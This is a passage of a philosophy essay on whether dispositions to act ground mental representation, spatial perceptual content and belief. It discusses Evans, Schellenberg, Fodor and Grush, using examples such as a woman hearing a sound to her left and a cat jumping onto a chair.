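# Dispositions, Representations and the Ascription of Belief

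## The question of which comes first

Some philosophers of mind hold that a creature's inner states represent the world because of how they dispose it to act. Others hold that the creature is disposed to act as it does because of what it represents. The debate first concerned people and animals. It now also bears on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, because anyone can observe what they do, but whether they believe anything is still disputed.

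A woman sitting at a table hears a sound to her left. She can turn to it, point at it or lean away from it without first having to work out which way left is. She also believes that there is beer in her fridge. If she wants a beer, she will go to the kitchen; if a guest asks whether there is any, she will say yes; if she opens the fridge and finds none, she will be surprised. In both cases, something in her is about the world, and she is ready to respond in ways that fit. The question is whether her readiness explains why that something is about the world, or whether its being about the world explains her readiness.

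### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. The stock example is fragility. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses a glass to explain the usual vocabulary. The glass's fragility is the disposition, shattering is the manifestation, and a blow provides the circumstances in which the disposition shows. A glass can have the disposition without ever showing it. For example, a glass that sits unbroken in a cupboard for years and is then melted down was fragile until it melted.

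There are counterexamples to the simple definition of a disposition, on which a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this definition before the counterexamples appeared. In one, a glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition, meaning that the disposition is present but something interferes with its showing. In another, C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow into a conductor that touched it, because the device would remove the disposition at that moment.

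Choi and Gundersen keep the simple definition. They reply that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not simply when struck. Manley and Wasserman prefer to change the definition. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. A packed glass therefore still counts as disposed to break when struck, since it has no packing in many of the possible cases where something strikes it. This account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, but nobody has a good way of counting the cases.

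Many mental states can mask a disposition. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives the example of someone who is disposed to interpret his colleagues' remarks charitably but fails to because he is asleep or in a foul mood. The failure does not count against his having the disposition if conditions are abnormal enough to excuse it. Similarly, the woman with the beer might tell her guest that there is none because she wants to keep it. Her disposition to say yes is behavioural, meaning that it manifests in outward behaviour, including speech, but her disposition to feel surprise at an empty fridge is not, since she could hide her surprise.

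A glass breaks when something hits it presumably because of some feature of its microstructure. The causal basis of a disposition is the underlying state of the thing that produces the disposition's manifestations. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, whose 1982 paper set the terms of the modern debate, define it as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. The same disposition can have different bases in different things. Some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak.

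It is harder to say whether the disposition itself causes anything. Molière mocked the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and explaining a breaking by fragility can seem just as empty. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue on different grounds that dispositions cause nothing, since the basis already fully accounts for the breaking. Their argument assumes that the disposition and its basis are two properties, and that a breaking cannot have two sufficient causes at once. David Armstrong rejected the first assumption, holding that the disposition is its basis. Jonathan Schaffer rejects the second, holding that events routinely have more than one sufficient cause. When a big rock breaks a window, for example, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it.

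The argument is therefore not decisive, but it helps explain why so many philosophers look for something underlying a person's dispositions. Someone who hears that the woman turned left because she was disposed to will want to know what in her produced the turn.

### Representations and beliefs

One possible cause of the turn is a mental representation, an internal state that stands for something and must be able to do so wrongly as well as rightly. If the sound came from a loudspeaker on her right and an echo fooled her, she still represented it, wrongly, as coming from the left.

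Any representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. A note on the fridge door that reads "beer inside" has the same content in pencil as in ink, though the vehicles differ. When the woman hears the sound, the vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity in her brain, and the content is that there is a sound to the left, but the pattern itself need not be on the left.

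Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that this requires neither doubt nor deliberation, and that most beliefs are as mundane as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a sentence and its translation into another language both express. A person can also hope or fear the same proposition that they believe.

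She also believes it while she is at work and thinking of other things. Philosophers call a belief "dispositional" when a person has it without currently thinking about it, and "occurrent" when she is thinking about it. The first label is confusing, because someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations can agree that there are dispositional beliefs in this sense.

### Four questions in one word

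Philosophers on every side of the dispute talk about what "grounds" what, and they do not all mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word for causal bases: the atomic structure of a vase grounds its fragility. Its entry on belief describes philosophers for whom representations matter to belief only so far as they ground a pattern of actual and potential behaviour. But Schellenberg (2007), in *Action and Self-Location in Perception*, writes that spatial concepts are themselves grounded in dispositions to act. In her sentence the dispositions do the grounding, while in the encyclopedia's sentences something else grounds the dispositions. That looks like a head-on collision. It need not be one, because the word "ground" can answer any of four questions:

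- What causes the behaviour?
- What gives an inner state its content?
- What makes it true that someone believes something?
- What entitles an observer to say that she believes it?

In current metaphysics, "grounding" usually means non-causal dependence, in which one fact holds in virtue of another. The questions about content and about belief concern grounding in this sense. The question about behaviour concerns causes, and the question about the observer concerns evidence.

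In the sound example, the woman turns her head because of a state of her auditory system together with her wish to see what made the noise. Why does that state have the content "to the left", when a very similar state would have meant "to the right"? The turn she actually made can't explain this, since she could have heard the sound in the same place and sat still. Perhaps the explanation is the whole range of movements for which the state prepares her, or the state's function of tracking sounds from that side. Either answer appeals to much more than the cause of this one movement.

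Whether she believes there is something to her left is a separate question. Suppose she is wearing headphones and knows it. She still hears the sound as coming from the left, and may even feel a pull to turn, but she believes that nothing is there. An onlooker who sees her head move but has not noticed the headphones has decent evidence that she believes something is there, even though she does not.

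Suppose she takes the headphones off and a friend holds her head still. The sound still seems to her to come from the left, and she still believes that something there made it. But she does not turn her head, so there is no turn to explain or for the onlooker to use as evidence. Holding her head changes what can be said about causes and evidence without changing the content of her experience or her belief.

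One can therefore say that an inner state causes the woman to turn, and also that her readiness to turn is part of what makes that state a representation of left. The slogans on either side tend to obscure this position. On this view, the vehicle (the neural pattern that carries the content) causes the behaviour, and her dispositions settle what the content is. The position is consistent, but it is no longer obvious that the content, rather than the vehicle, explains the behaviour. Anyone who thinks that she turns left because of what she hears, and not merely because of a neural pattern that happens to have that content, will find this account incomplete.

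### Evans, Schellenberg and Fodor

Gareth Evans (1946–1980), a British philosopher, addressed the question about content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, he held that perception gets its spatial content from complicated relations between perceptual input and behaviour, but he did not reduce perception to dispositions to behave. This content concerns egocentric space, meaning space represented from the subject's own position, as left, right, near, far, up and down. A later paper, *The structure of egocentric space*, cites his remark in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that "egocentric space" refers to a way of representing space, not a special kind of space.

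Susanna Schellenberg takes up a related idea of Evans's and agrees that dispositions explain spatial concepts rather than the reverse. But she adds that perception depends on the capacity to act, not on any actual movement, past or present, and that perceivers must also represent their own location as the place from which they perceive and would act.

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher, held that representations come first. In his view, thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner "language of thought", and a person believes something when a sentence with that content plays the right part in her reasoning and planning. Her dispositions to act follow from what she represents together with what she wants.

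The three address slightly different questions about slightly different things. Evans and Schellenberg write about the spatial content of perception, and Schellenberg limits her argument to sight, while Fodor writes about thought in general. A reader could side with Evans about the sound and with Fodor about the beer. A fairly small range of movements suits a thing on one's left, but no particular movement suits the presence of beer in a fridge. One person might fetch it, while another, who has given up drinking, might ask a friend to take it away.

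### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers generally agree that belief shows itself in action. In *Dispositions*, Mumford (1998) uses belief as an example of a mental state that, when ascribed to someone, implies something about how they are disposed to behave. Philosophers disagree about whether being disposed to act as though there is beer in the fridge amounts to believing there is, or is only an outward sign of the belief. There are three main accounts.

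Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. On this view, a woman's belief that there is beer in the fridge consists of dispositions to look there when she wants one, to say yes when asked if there is any, and so on. Traditional dispositionalists counted only behavioural dispositions. More recent ones, including Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to feel surprise or to draw a conclusion privately.

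Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have a representation with that content playing the right role in one's mind. The role matters because the woman could also represent beer in the fridge while merely hoping it is there. To count as a belief, the representation has to be available for drawing inferences and for working out how to get what she wants. Philosophers sometimes describe such a representation, metaphorically, as being in the "belief box". Representationalists do not have to accept Fodor's inner sentences, and some think the representations are more like maps.

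Interpretationism is the view that a person believes something if a good interpretation of her behaviour and surroundings has her believing it. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system, and expecting it to act rationally on them, captures patterns in its behaviour that someone looking only at its physics or design would miss. Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out her words and her beliefs together, from what she does and says. Like dispositionalists, interpretationists care more about patterns of action than about inner structure, but they consider only behaviour that an outsider could observe. Dennett and Davidson both accept the awkward consequence that two incompatible interpretations may fit everything a person does and would do equally well.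 If she believes there is beer in the fridge on one interpretation but not on the other, there may be no fact about which is correct.

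## Evans on how perception gets its spatial content from action

When someone hears a sound to her left, she experiences it as being on the left. Gareth Evans wanted to know what gives her experience this spatial content. He answered in a few pages of chapter 6 of *The Varieties of Reference*, and many philosophers have built on his answer since.

Evans begins with the words one would use to describe what a person hears. The natural words are egocentric, such as "to the left" or "behind me". A street address would not do, because she can hear where a sound is without knowing what street she is on. Evans holds that egocentric words get part of their meaning from their connections with what the person does.

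### Why information is not enough

A sound from the left reaches a listener's left ear slightly before her right, and the gap changes as the source moves. The signals from her ears therefore vary with the position of the sound, and in that sense they carry information about it. Evans grants this but thinks it does not fully explain how she perceives where the sound is. The shadow of a lamp post varies with the position of the sun, but nobody supposes that the lamp post perceives where the sun is. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Evans writes that an input has spatial significance for an organism only if it has a place in a complex network of connections between perceptual input and behaviour.

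The phrase "for an organism" matters because the signals in the woman's auditory nerve could have spatial significance for someone else. An engineer who recorded them could work out where the sound was. But the woman does not read her own nerves. Even if she did, she could conclude that the sound was on the left only if she could already think of things as being on the left, which is the ability Evans wants to explain.

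Evans explains the spatial content of perception by what the perceiver is ready to do. Mandrigin (2019), in *The where of bodily awareness*, quotes his claim that having spatial perceptual information "consists at least partly in being disposed to do various things". What the perceiver actually does also depends on her other beliefs and desires.

Mandrigin extends the account to bodily sensations and points out that it explains why they guide action so easily. Someone who feels a mosquito bite on her leg can scratch it without thinking about how to move her hand. If the feeling located the bite in terms unrelated to movement, she would need a further step to work out how to move her hand. This supports Evans only weakly, since her brain might take that step without her noticing.

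As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Evans is asking how a creature can think of places as left or right at all. This is a different question from how a creature that can already think of such places works out which one a sound comes from, where an urge to turn left might serve as a clue. On his view, the woman does not consult her readiness to turn to find out where the sound is. Without a rich set of connections between her senses and her behaviour, nothing would seem to her to be anywhere.

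### Why the behaviour is not a list of muscle movements

Evans's examples of behaviour, "extending the arm" and "walking forward two feet", describe what a person does in her surroundings. He does not explain "left" by the muscles she would use to turn left. No list of muscle contractions covers reaching to the left, because there are infinitely many ways to move a hand to a given place, and infinitely many patterns of muscular force that would produce each of them.

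Evans accepts that it may be impossible to translate talk of left and right into talk of muscles. His argument requires only that spatial words get part of their meaning from actions, and that a person can show in her behaviour, without calculating, that she has spatial information. There are indefinitely many ways she can show it.

The account now looks circular, because it explains hearing something on the left by a readiness to do things such as reach to the left. Evans replies that the words for perceived positions and the words for bodily movements belong to one "holistic" structure, in which neither set is more basic. Buying and selling are similar, since nobody could understand buying without some idea of selling, yet neither notion is mysterious. In the same way, "to the left" gives the content both of what the woman hears and of what she is about to do, and Evans thinks this is no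 coincidence.

So Evans can hold that spatial content requires dispositions to act, and still deny that a creature's actions first have spatial content of their own, which its perceptions then get from them.

### One space or several

In his *New Theory of Vision* (1709), the classic early attempt to explain spatial perception by action, George Berkeley thought that sight gets its sense of distance from touch, and he had to distinguish a visual space from a tangible one. Evans treats hearing and touch alike. "There is only one egocentric space," he writes, "because there is only one behavioural space." Suppose that the woman's phone buzzes under a cushion to her left, and she slides her hand under the cushion and feels the phone's edge. Evans thinks that the buzz and the edge both prepare her to reach to the same place, so she does not have to match a heard place with a felt one.

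Adrian Alsmith, in *The structure of egocentric space*, accepts the conclusion but suspects that Evans reached it too quickly. His worry is that the parts of a body can move separately. Suppose the woman's chest faces the table and she turns her head 30 degrees to the right. A cup 15 degrees to the right of where her chest points is then 15 degrees to the left of where her nose points, so it is unclear whether the cup is on her left or her right. When experimenters asked people where things lay from an avatar's point of view, both its head and its torso affected the answers, and people differed in how much weight they gave to each.

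Other senses raise the same problem. Someone who feels an object in her hand feels parts of it as lying towards her thumb, wherever her hand is. Even hearing does not have a single centre. Neelon, Brungart and Simpson (2004) found that listeners judge the direction of sounds within 30 degrees of straight ahead from a point near the front of the head, but judge sounds more than about 60 degrees to the side from a point further back, between the ears.

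How do all these sets of directions make up one space? Alsmith goes through several answers that do not mention action:

- People may perceive from only one centre at a time and switch between centres too fast to notice. He has no decisive argument against this, but the cup seems to call for two centres at once.
- Vision may impose its directions on the other senses. But people hear sounds from all around them, and the visual field takes in at most a third of that circle.
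- The brain may convert positions relative to the hand into positions relative to the head, using its information about where the hand is. It probably does, but it might convert only between the pairs that a task requires, and then nothing would tie all of them together.
- There may be one master set of directions, fixed to the head or to the torso. The head carries the eyes, the ears and the organs of balance, while the torso is steadier. Each suits some tasks better than the other, and there is no obvious reason why the brain should choose.

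His own answer goes back to Evans. He imagines a subject called Split, who sees from one virtual body, hears from a second and feels from a third. Even if the three bodies occupy exactly the same place, Split's experience is not unified. Suppose she sees something attractive and hears something threatening in the same direction. She locates the attractive thing relative to the body that sees and the threat relative to the body that hears, so she cannot act on both until she works out where they are relative to whichever body she is going to move. Ordinary people do not have this problem because they perceive everything they see, hear or feel in relation to the one body with which they act.

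This seems right about Split, and it also helps with the cup. To face the cup, the woman must turn her head to the left or her chest to the right. These are different movements of one body, so they don't conflict. But Alsmith has defended a weaker claim than Evans's. The woman has one body and acts as one agent, but there are still several sets of directions, and her actions draw on different sets at different times. In this weaker claim, "one behavioural space" means only that the sets fit together in action.

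Two stroke patients cast doubt even on that. Mandrigin describes KE and JO, who could detect a touch on the hand. Experimenters asked them to show where the touch was by pointing either at the hand itself or at a diagram of it. KE did better with the diagram, and JO with her own hand. Frédérique de Vignemont takes such evidence to show that there is more than one type of representation of bodily space, and argues in *Bodily spatial content* that only one of them is linked to action. Mandrigin replies that people can do better at one task than at another without using two representations. Both tasks are also forms of pointing, so KE's good performance with the diagram does not show that he felt the touch somewhere without being disposed to do anything about it. It does suggest that a single sensation can come with dispositions to locate it in different places.

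A more basic doubt about Evans is whether action plays any role in spatial content. Briscoe separates two claims in Evans's proposal, and a person can accept the first, that visual experience represents space from the perceiver's own position, without giving action a role. Dominic Gregory, whom Alsmith quotes, finds it "bizarre" to suppose that the directions of sights and sounds come from their relations to what we might do. After all, a photograph shows some things to the left of others from a certain point of view, even though it cannot act. Evans could reply that the photograph shows things as on the left only to someone who looks at it, and that the question is how things come to be on the left for her. But this reply only returns to his question without showing that action is the answer.

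### Which dispositions matter

The philosopher Rick Grush has done the most to turn Evans's proposal into a detailed theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he draws two distinctions in a 2007 paper.

One distinction is between knowing what an action will lead to and knowing which action will reach a goal. A weak chess player may see that a series of moves forces checkmate once someone shows it to her, although she could never have found it herself. Some philosophers, including Alva Noë, explain perception mainly by knowledge of the first kind. They hold that to perceive a thing's place or shape, a person must know how her sensations would change as she moved. Grush, following Evans, appeals to knowledge of the second kind. To hear a sound as coming from the left, a listener has to be in a state that would make her turn the correct way if she wanted to face it. She does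 not have to predict how the sound would change if she turned her head.

Noë and Grush differ on how blind people perceive their surroundings with devices that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on the skin. On Noë's view, users come to perceive things around them when they can anticipate how the touches will change as they move. Grush's view is that they do so when their brains have learned to use the touches, together with signals about posture, to prepare actions directed at things in front of the camera.

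Grush uses his other distinction to answer an objection that Mohan Matthen raised in 1988 against theories on which perceiving something is being ready to respond to it. The psychologist J. G. Taylor had defended a bold version of this view in the 1960s, on which perceiving just is being ready for many actions at once. Matthen objects that there is "no such thing as the proper response" to what we perceive. If there is a wasp on the woman's left, she may swat it, back away or keep still. If no particular response goes with perceiving a wasp on the left, then no set of responses can make it the case that she perceives one there.

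Grush replies that Matthen has the wrong dispositions in mind. A disposition to swat or to flee is type-specifying, meaning that it settles what kind of thing she does. Where the wasp seems to be does not depend on that. It depends on detail-specifying dispositions, which settle how she would do whatever she decides to do. If she swats, her hand goes this way and not that way. If she looks, her eyes and head turn by a certain amount. The position of the wasp leaves her free to choose the kind of action, but once she has chosen, it leaves only a narrow range of ways to carry it out. (To narrow the range enough, one may have to add that people prefer smooth movements to jerky ones.)

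This is a good reply for positions. It also works for size and shape, because a wide cup requires a wider grip than a narrow one. It does not work for colour, because people reach the same way for a red cup and a blue one of the same size. Matthen's objection therefore still holds against extending Evans's account to everything people perceive.

The reply is also incomplete for position. Swatting a wasp on the left moves the hand left, while backing away moves the body right. Both are responses to a thing on the left, but using the wasp's position to explain what they have in common would assume what the dispositions were supposed to explain. Grush needs another way to explain why dispositions to make such different movements belong together, and his neural model offers one.

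### Grush's model

Part of the model comes from research on the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain. People with damage there have trouble perceiving and acting in the space around them. Researchers have found cells in the region that respond to a mixture of sensory signals and signals about posture. Grush reports in *Space, time and objects* (2009) that recordings from single cells show no map of the surrounding space with one cell for each place, though the effects of damage might lead one to expect such a map.

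A computer simulation by Zipser and Andersen (1988) suggested what such cells might be doing. They gave an artificial neural network the position of a spot of light on the retina and the direction the eye was pointing. They trained it, by adjusting its connections after each error, to give the direction of the light relative to the head. Each unit between the input and the output responded most to light at one place on the retina, and less the further away the light fell, following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. The unit multiplied this response by a factor that rose or fell linearly as the eye turned. Each output was a weighted sum of these units' activities.

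A function that serves as a building block in such sums is a basis function. In Grush's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the weighted sums go straight to movement. Each type of action A, such as turning the head or grasping, has its own set of weights. In the simple case of one eye that turns left and right, the command for A is

m(A) = Σᵢ wᵢ(A) · Gᵢ(r) · Lᵢ(e)

Here r is the position of the light on the retina, e is the position of the eye in the head, Gᵢ is the bell-shaped curve of unit i, Lᵢ is its straight-line factor, and wᵢ(A) is the weight that action A gives to the unit. The weights could be the strengths of connections between neurons.

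Angles to the right are positive, and r is the angle from the line of sight to the light. The direction of the light relative to the head is then r + e. If a light appears at +10 degrees on the retina while the eyes point to −20, it lies at −10, or 10 degrees to the left of where the head points. If a light appears at −10 on the retina while the eyes point straight ahead, at 0, it also lies at −10. The light falls on different parts of the retina in the two cases, but in both the woman must turn her head 10 degrees to the left to face it.

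Two made-up units are enough to show how one formula can do this. Unit 1 responds most to light at +10 on the retina, and its straight-line factor rises from 0 when the eyes are at −40 to 1 when they are at +40. Unit 2 responds most to light at −10, and its factor falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. Both units' bell curves have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The weights for Units 1 and 2 are −33.7 and −15.4 for turning the head, and 50.9 and −26.9 for moving the eyes alone.

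| Light on retina | Eyes | Activity of unit 1 | Activity of unit 2 | Head turn | Eye movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −20 | 0.25 | 0.102 | −10 | +10 |
| −10 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.5 | −10 | −10 |

In the first row, for example, the head turn is 0.25 × (−33.7) + 0.102 × (−15.4), or about −10. The same two activities with the other weights give an eye movement of about +10, which is also correct, because eyes that point to −20 must move right to reach a light at −10. (It is always possible to find two weights that fit two cases. A network that had to get every combination of r and e right would need many more units.)

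Grush can use the model to explain what swatting and backing away have in common. When the woman sees the wasp, her cortex produces one set of activities, and different weights turn that set into each movement. Neither unit in the table stands for "10 degrees to the left". The two cases count as the same place relative to the head because they lead to the same head turn, although their activities are quite different. This is close to what Evans had in mind, with numbers in place of his "complex network". Since the network is in the cortex, it could also survive an injury that left her unable to move.

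But the arithmetic does not support Evans's view over his opponents'. Zipser and Andersen's network had no body and produced no movements, only the direction of the light. Someone who thinks that representations come first can say that the units represent the direction, and that the weights for head turns and eye movements use that representation. Grush would say that the units carry a direction only because such weights can turn their activity into suitable movements. Both descriptions fit the same formula, so an argument for either must rest on something else.

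### Where the content of action comes from

Susan Hurley raised a different objection in 1998, which is that the spatial content of intentions is just as puzzling as that of perception. If an experience is about something on the left because it prepares a person to reach left, the person's intention to reach left also has a spatial content that needs explaining. Hurley calls the mistake of treating the content of intentions as needing no explanation "the myth of the giving". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares explaining perception this way to moving a debt from one credit card to another.

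Evans's holism is a reply to this. He thinks that perception and action get their spatial content together, so he does not explain the content of perception by an independent content of action. Grush's states are similarly two-sided, since signals from the senses and from posture produce them, and they produce movement. The encyclopedia likens them to a conditional sentence. The meaning of "if it rains, the match is off" can't be given by the part about rain alone or the part about the match alone.

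Comparing Grush's model to a conditional sentence helps less than it seems to, because a conditional gets its meaning from parts that already have meaning. In the model, one side consists of signals from the eye and its muscles and the other of commands to move, and neither has a meaning to begin with. If the spatial content belongs to neither side alone, it is still unclear where it comes from.

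Evans might answer that behaviour can have a direction without having a content, as when a ball rolls to the left without representing anything. If what matters is that certain inputs lead to movements that really go to the left, then perception need not get its content from an intention, and Hurley's objection no longer applies. But this answer makes it hard to deny that very simple machines have spatial content. A solar panel that follows the sun has an input that varies with the sun's direction and makes the panel turn the right way, yet few people would say that the sun seems to the panel to be on its left. Evans requires a complex network of connections, and the panel has only one. But complexity comes in degrees, and it is difficult to say where between the panel and the woman spatial content begins, or why more connections of the same kind should produce it.

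Grush himself thinks that something else is necessary. In *Skill and Spatial Content*, he distinguishes a theory of content from a theory of representation, and credits Evans with working on both, though Evans did not live to finish the second. In his later work, Grush says that the basis functions on their own only extract spatial information from various signals. They represent things when they work inside what he calls an emulator, the brain's model of the body and its surroundings. The brain uses this model to estimate what is going on, and corrects the estimate by comparing it with what the senses deliver. It can also run the model while the body is idle, to imagine or plan a movement. A solar panel that only reacts to light has nothing like this. If representing where things are requires an emulator, then being disposed to act in the right way is not enough.

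## Schellenberg on dispositions to act and knowing where one is

Evans wanted to know how a sound can seem to come from the left. Schellenberg draws on Evans's answer to explain how we can see the shape and size that things really have, even though we always see them from a particular place. The woman at the table usually sees her plate at a slant, yet she sees that it is round. She also sees that two cups are the same size, although one is twice as far away as the other.

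Schellenberg calls a thing's own shape and size its intrinsic properties. Its situation-dependent properties are a function of its intrinsic properties and the perceiver's location. One example is the angle it takes up in the perceiver's view. A cup 10 centimetres tall takes up about 11 degrees from half a metre away and about 6 degrees from a metre. But a jug 20 centimetres tall also takes up about 11 degrees from a metre away, so the perceiver cannot tell how tall a thing is from the angle alone.

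Vision scientists can ask how the brain works out size from such angles and other signals, but Schellenberg asks what the woman herself must understand. Schellenberg thinks it would be too demanding to require that the woman have the concept of a solid object, with a back as well as a front, because perception is a primitive skill that creatures may have without such concepts. The concept may also be a result of the perception rather than a precondition for it, since people plausibly have the concept only because they already perceive things as solid.

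### Two objections to Noë

Noë answers that the woman sees the plate as round because she knows, without putting it into words, that its elliptical look would widen into a circle if she leaned over it. In *Precis of Action in perception*, Noë (2006) models all perceiving on a blind person tapping her way around a cluttered space.

Schellenberg doubts that plates normally look elliptical. A painter may learn to see the flat outline, but most people see a round plate tilted away from them. But Noë could give up the flat outlines and keep the rest of his view, and Schellenberg has two more fundamental objections.

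Schellenberg makes the unification objection to the idea that perceiving an object requires knowing its different looks. Suppose the woman sees a mug with its handle showing, walks round the table, and sees a mug with no handle in view. To see these as two views of one mug, she must be able to tell this case from one in which somebody has swapped the mug for another just like it. Knowing how a mug's look changes with position does not help, since the second mug would fit the same pattern. Even if it is the same mug, Noë still has to explain how she combines the two looks into the perception of one object.

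The sentient statue objection is about a statue that can see but cannot move itself. Workmen push it around a room on a trolley, and it learns how the look of things changes as it rolls past them. If perceiving shapes requires only this kind of knowledge, the statue can perceive them as well as anyone, and it is hard to see why a perceiver must be an agent.

Noë can exclude the statue because he holds that only creatures that move themselves can learn these patterns. Schellenberg replies that nobody could then see a shape without first having moved around something of that shape, yet people easily see unfamiliar shapes. This reply is weaker than her other points. Someone who has learned how edges and curves behave could perhaps combine that knowledge when she meets a new shape, much as she understands new sentences made of familiar words.

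### Spatial know-how

Schellenberg considers whether a perceiver might place things on a map that has no point of view. One can think of a circle this way, as all the points at the same distance from a centre, but nobody can see or even visualise an elephant except from some side. Sean Kelly suggests that a perceiver takes things to be *seen* from other places too. He follows Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that the back of his lamp is the face it "shows" to the chimney. The woman would then have many actual viewpoints to combine.

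Schellenberg calls her own view the spatial know-how thesis. On this view, the woman only has to perceive the plate as something she *could* see from other places, and need not know how it would look from them. A single look can therefore be enough, so Schellenberg concludes that the unification objection does not apply to her view.

The woman could see her cup from the chair on the other side of the table. That chair could be the centre of an "allocentric" frame of reference, which is one centred somewhere other than on the perceiver. Schellenberg does not think that such a frame is enough. Some animals find their way by relating places only to a fixed point, such as the North or South Pole, but she doubts that this information could enter their conscious perception. In Schellenberg's view, the woman must also think of the chair as a place from which she could see and act. Schellenberg uses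 Grush's term for such a place, an "alter-ego vantage point".

Suppose the cup is 40 centimetres in front of the woman and 30 to the left, and the other chair is a metre straight ahead. To someone sitting there and facing her, the cup would be 60 centimetres in front and 30 to the right. She only has to understand that if she sat there, she would be disposed to act on the cup differently; she does not have to work out where it would be. Schellenberg describes an "intentional web" of the directions and distances a perceiver would have to move to reach the things around her. The web's centre changes whenever she changes position.

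### The direction of explanation

This web needs directions such as left and up, and Schellenberg asks what fixes them. She argues that the position of the eyes or head does not. When the woman turns her head to the left, things to the left of her body do not start to seem in front of her. (Alsmith describes experiments with avatars that suggest this is less clear than Schellenberg thinks.) When she tilts her head, the furniture does not seem about to slide away. If the concepts of left and up fixed the directions, a creature without those concepts could not see anything as being to the left.

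Schellenberg concludes that which way is up for a perceiver depends on how she is disposed to move her body, given its posture. Schellenberg does not mind calling this know-how a grasp of spatial concepts, as long as we also ascribe those concepts to any creature that can move towards objects and see their shapes. But she denies that the concepts make the movements possible. "The direction of explanation goes the other way," she writes. Dispositions to act produce the orientation that lets a perceiver locate things, and they ground whatever spatial concepts the perceiver has.

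Only the claim about grounding conflicts with the view that representations come first. "Bringing about" an orientation presumably means causing it, and Fodor could accept that moving around helps cause a child's sense of direction.

Schellenberg argues for the claim about grounding by ruling out the alternatives, but she leaves out the possibility that the woman's brain represents the position of her head relative to her trunk and to gravity, using signals from her neck and the balance organs in her inner ears. Such a representation could keep the room looking steady when she tilts her head, and it would not require a concept of up. So even if Schellenberg is right that concepts do not come first, simpler representations might still fix the directions and explain the woman's dispositions to move.

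### The cat and the chair

Schellenberg thinks that perceiving shape and size takes more than dispositions. According to her self-location thesis, the woman can see past her own point of view only if she also represents her location as the place from which she sees and would act. Neither perception nor action alone could give her this representation. What she sees and how she could act both change as she moves in relation to things, and these changes let her "triangulate back" to her own position.

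The representation is modest because the woman attends to the plate, not to herself, and sees it as to the left rather than to *her* left. In the earlier *Perception Involving Action*, Schellenberg required perceivers to be aware of themselves as the ones who perceive and act, but she dropped this requirement in 2007.

She uses a cat to show how little is involved. A cat about to jump onto a chair may not see it as a chair, but it does see something that it can jump onto, and it gauges the distance. Schellenberg claims that the cat's own location must figure in its perception, or it could not flex its muscles in the right way to land on the seat. In her view, we have to ascribe this representation to cats to explain what they do. (She leaves open whether cats perceive intrinsic shapes.)

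Here a representation explains behaviour, which looks like the order of explanation that she had just rejected. Has representation come first after all?

It has not, if her two claims explain different things. The cat's dispositions to act fix the axes of its egocentric space, so that things can be up or left for it at all. Within that space, the cat represents where it is in relation to the chair, and this explains why it jumps as far as it does on this occasion. Traffic lights are similar. A red light means "stop" partly because drivers are generally disposed to stop at one, but the explanation of why a particular driver braked is that the light was red.

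Schellenberg's later article *De Se Content and De Hinc Content* (2016) supports this reading. She writes that representing one's location requires a map with a point of origin and axes, and that dispositions to act determine the axes. But she also says that the capacities for spatial representation, perception and action "come bundled together", and that one cannot account for any of them without the others. This view is close to Evans's holism. It allows dispositions to come before spatial concepts, but not before spatial representation in general.

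I also doubt that the cat has to represent its own location. The relevant distance is from the cat to the chair, but the cat always jumps from where it is, so its brain might register how far away the chair is without representing the point from which that distance is measured. Similarly, a parking sensor beeps faster as the car gets closer to a wall, though nothing in the sensor represents the car.

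Schwenkler, in *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the 'Point of View'*, discusses a similar position about human sight, which he calls the Minimal View. On this view, the fact that a perceiver sees from somewhere does not mean that her sight represents her location. John Campbell, who defends the view, says that sight represents things as "to the right" and not as "to the right of" anyone. Schellenberg uses this distinction to explain how a perceiver can represent her location without being aware of herself, but Campbell himself concludes that her location is not part of what she sees.

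Schwenkler uses an illusion to argue against the Minimal View. A person sits inside a large, striped, rotating drum. At first she sees the drum turning, but soon it seems to stand still while she seems to spin the other way. In both experiences, a stripe may be first to her right, then straight ahead, then to her left, so a description that mentions only where the stripes are leaves out the difference. Schwenkler rejects several other ways of describing the difference without mentioning the perceiver's location.

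If he is right, sight sometimes represents where the perceiver is, but that does not establish Schellenberg's stronger claim that people represent their location whenever they perceive a thing's shape or size. Even if the cat does not represent its own location, it must still register the distance to the chair. It can misjudge that distance and fall short, so a representation would still help to explain the jump.

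### A capacity that one need not use

Schellenberg uses a distinction from Aristotle's *De Anima* to explain how perception could depend on action even though people can perceive without moving. Someone born with the capacity to speak a language may grow up to speak English. Her developed capacity to speak English, which she keeps even while asleep, is called first actuality. Her exercise of that capacity when she talks is called second actuality.

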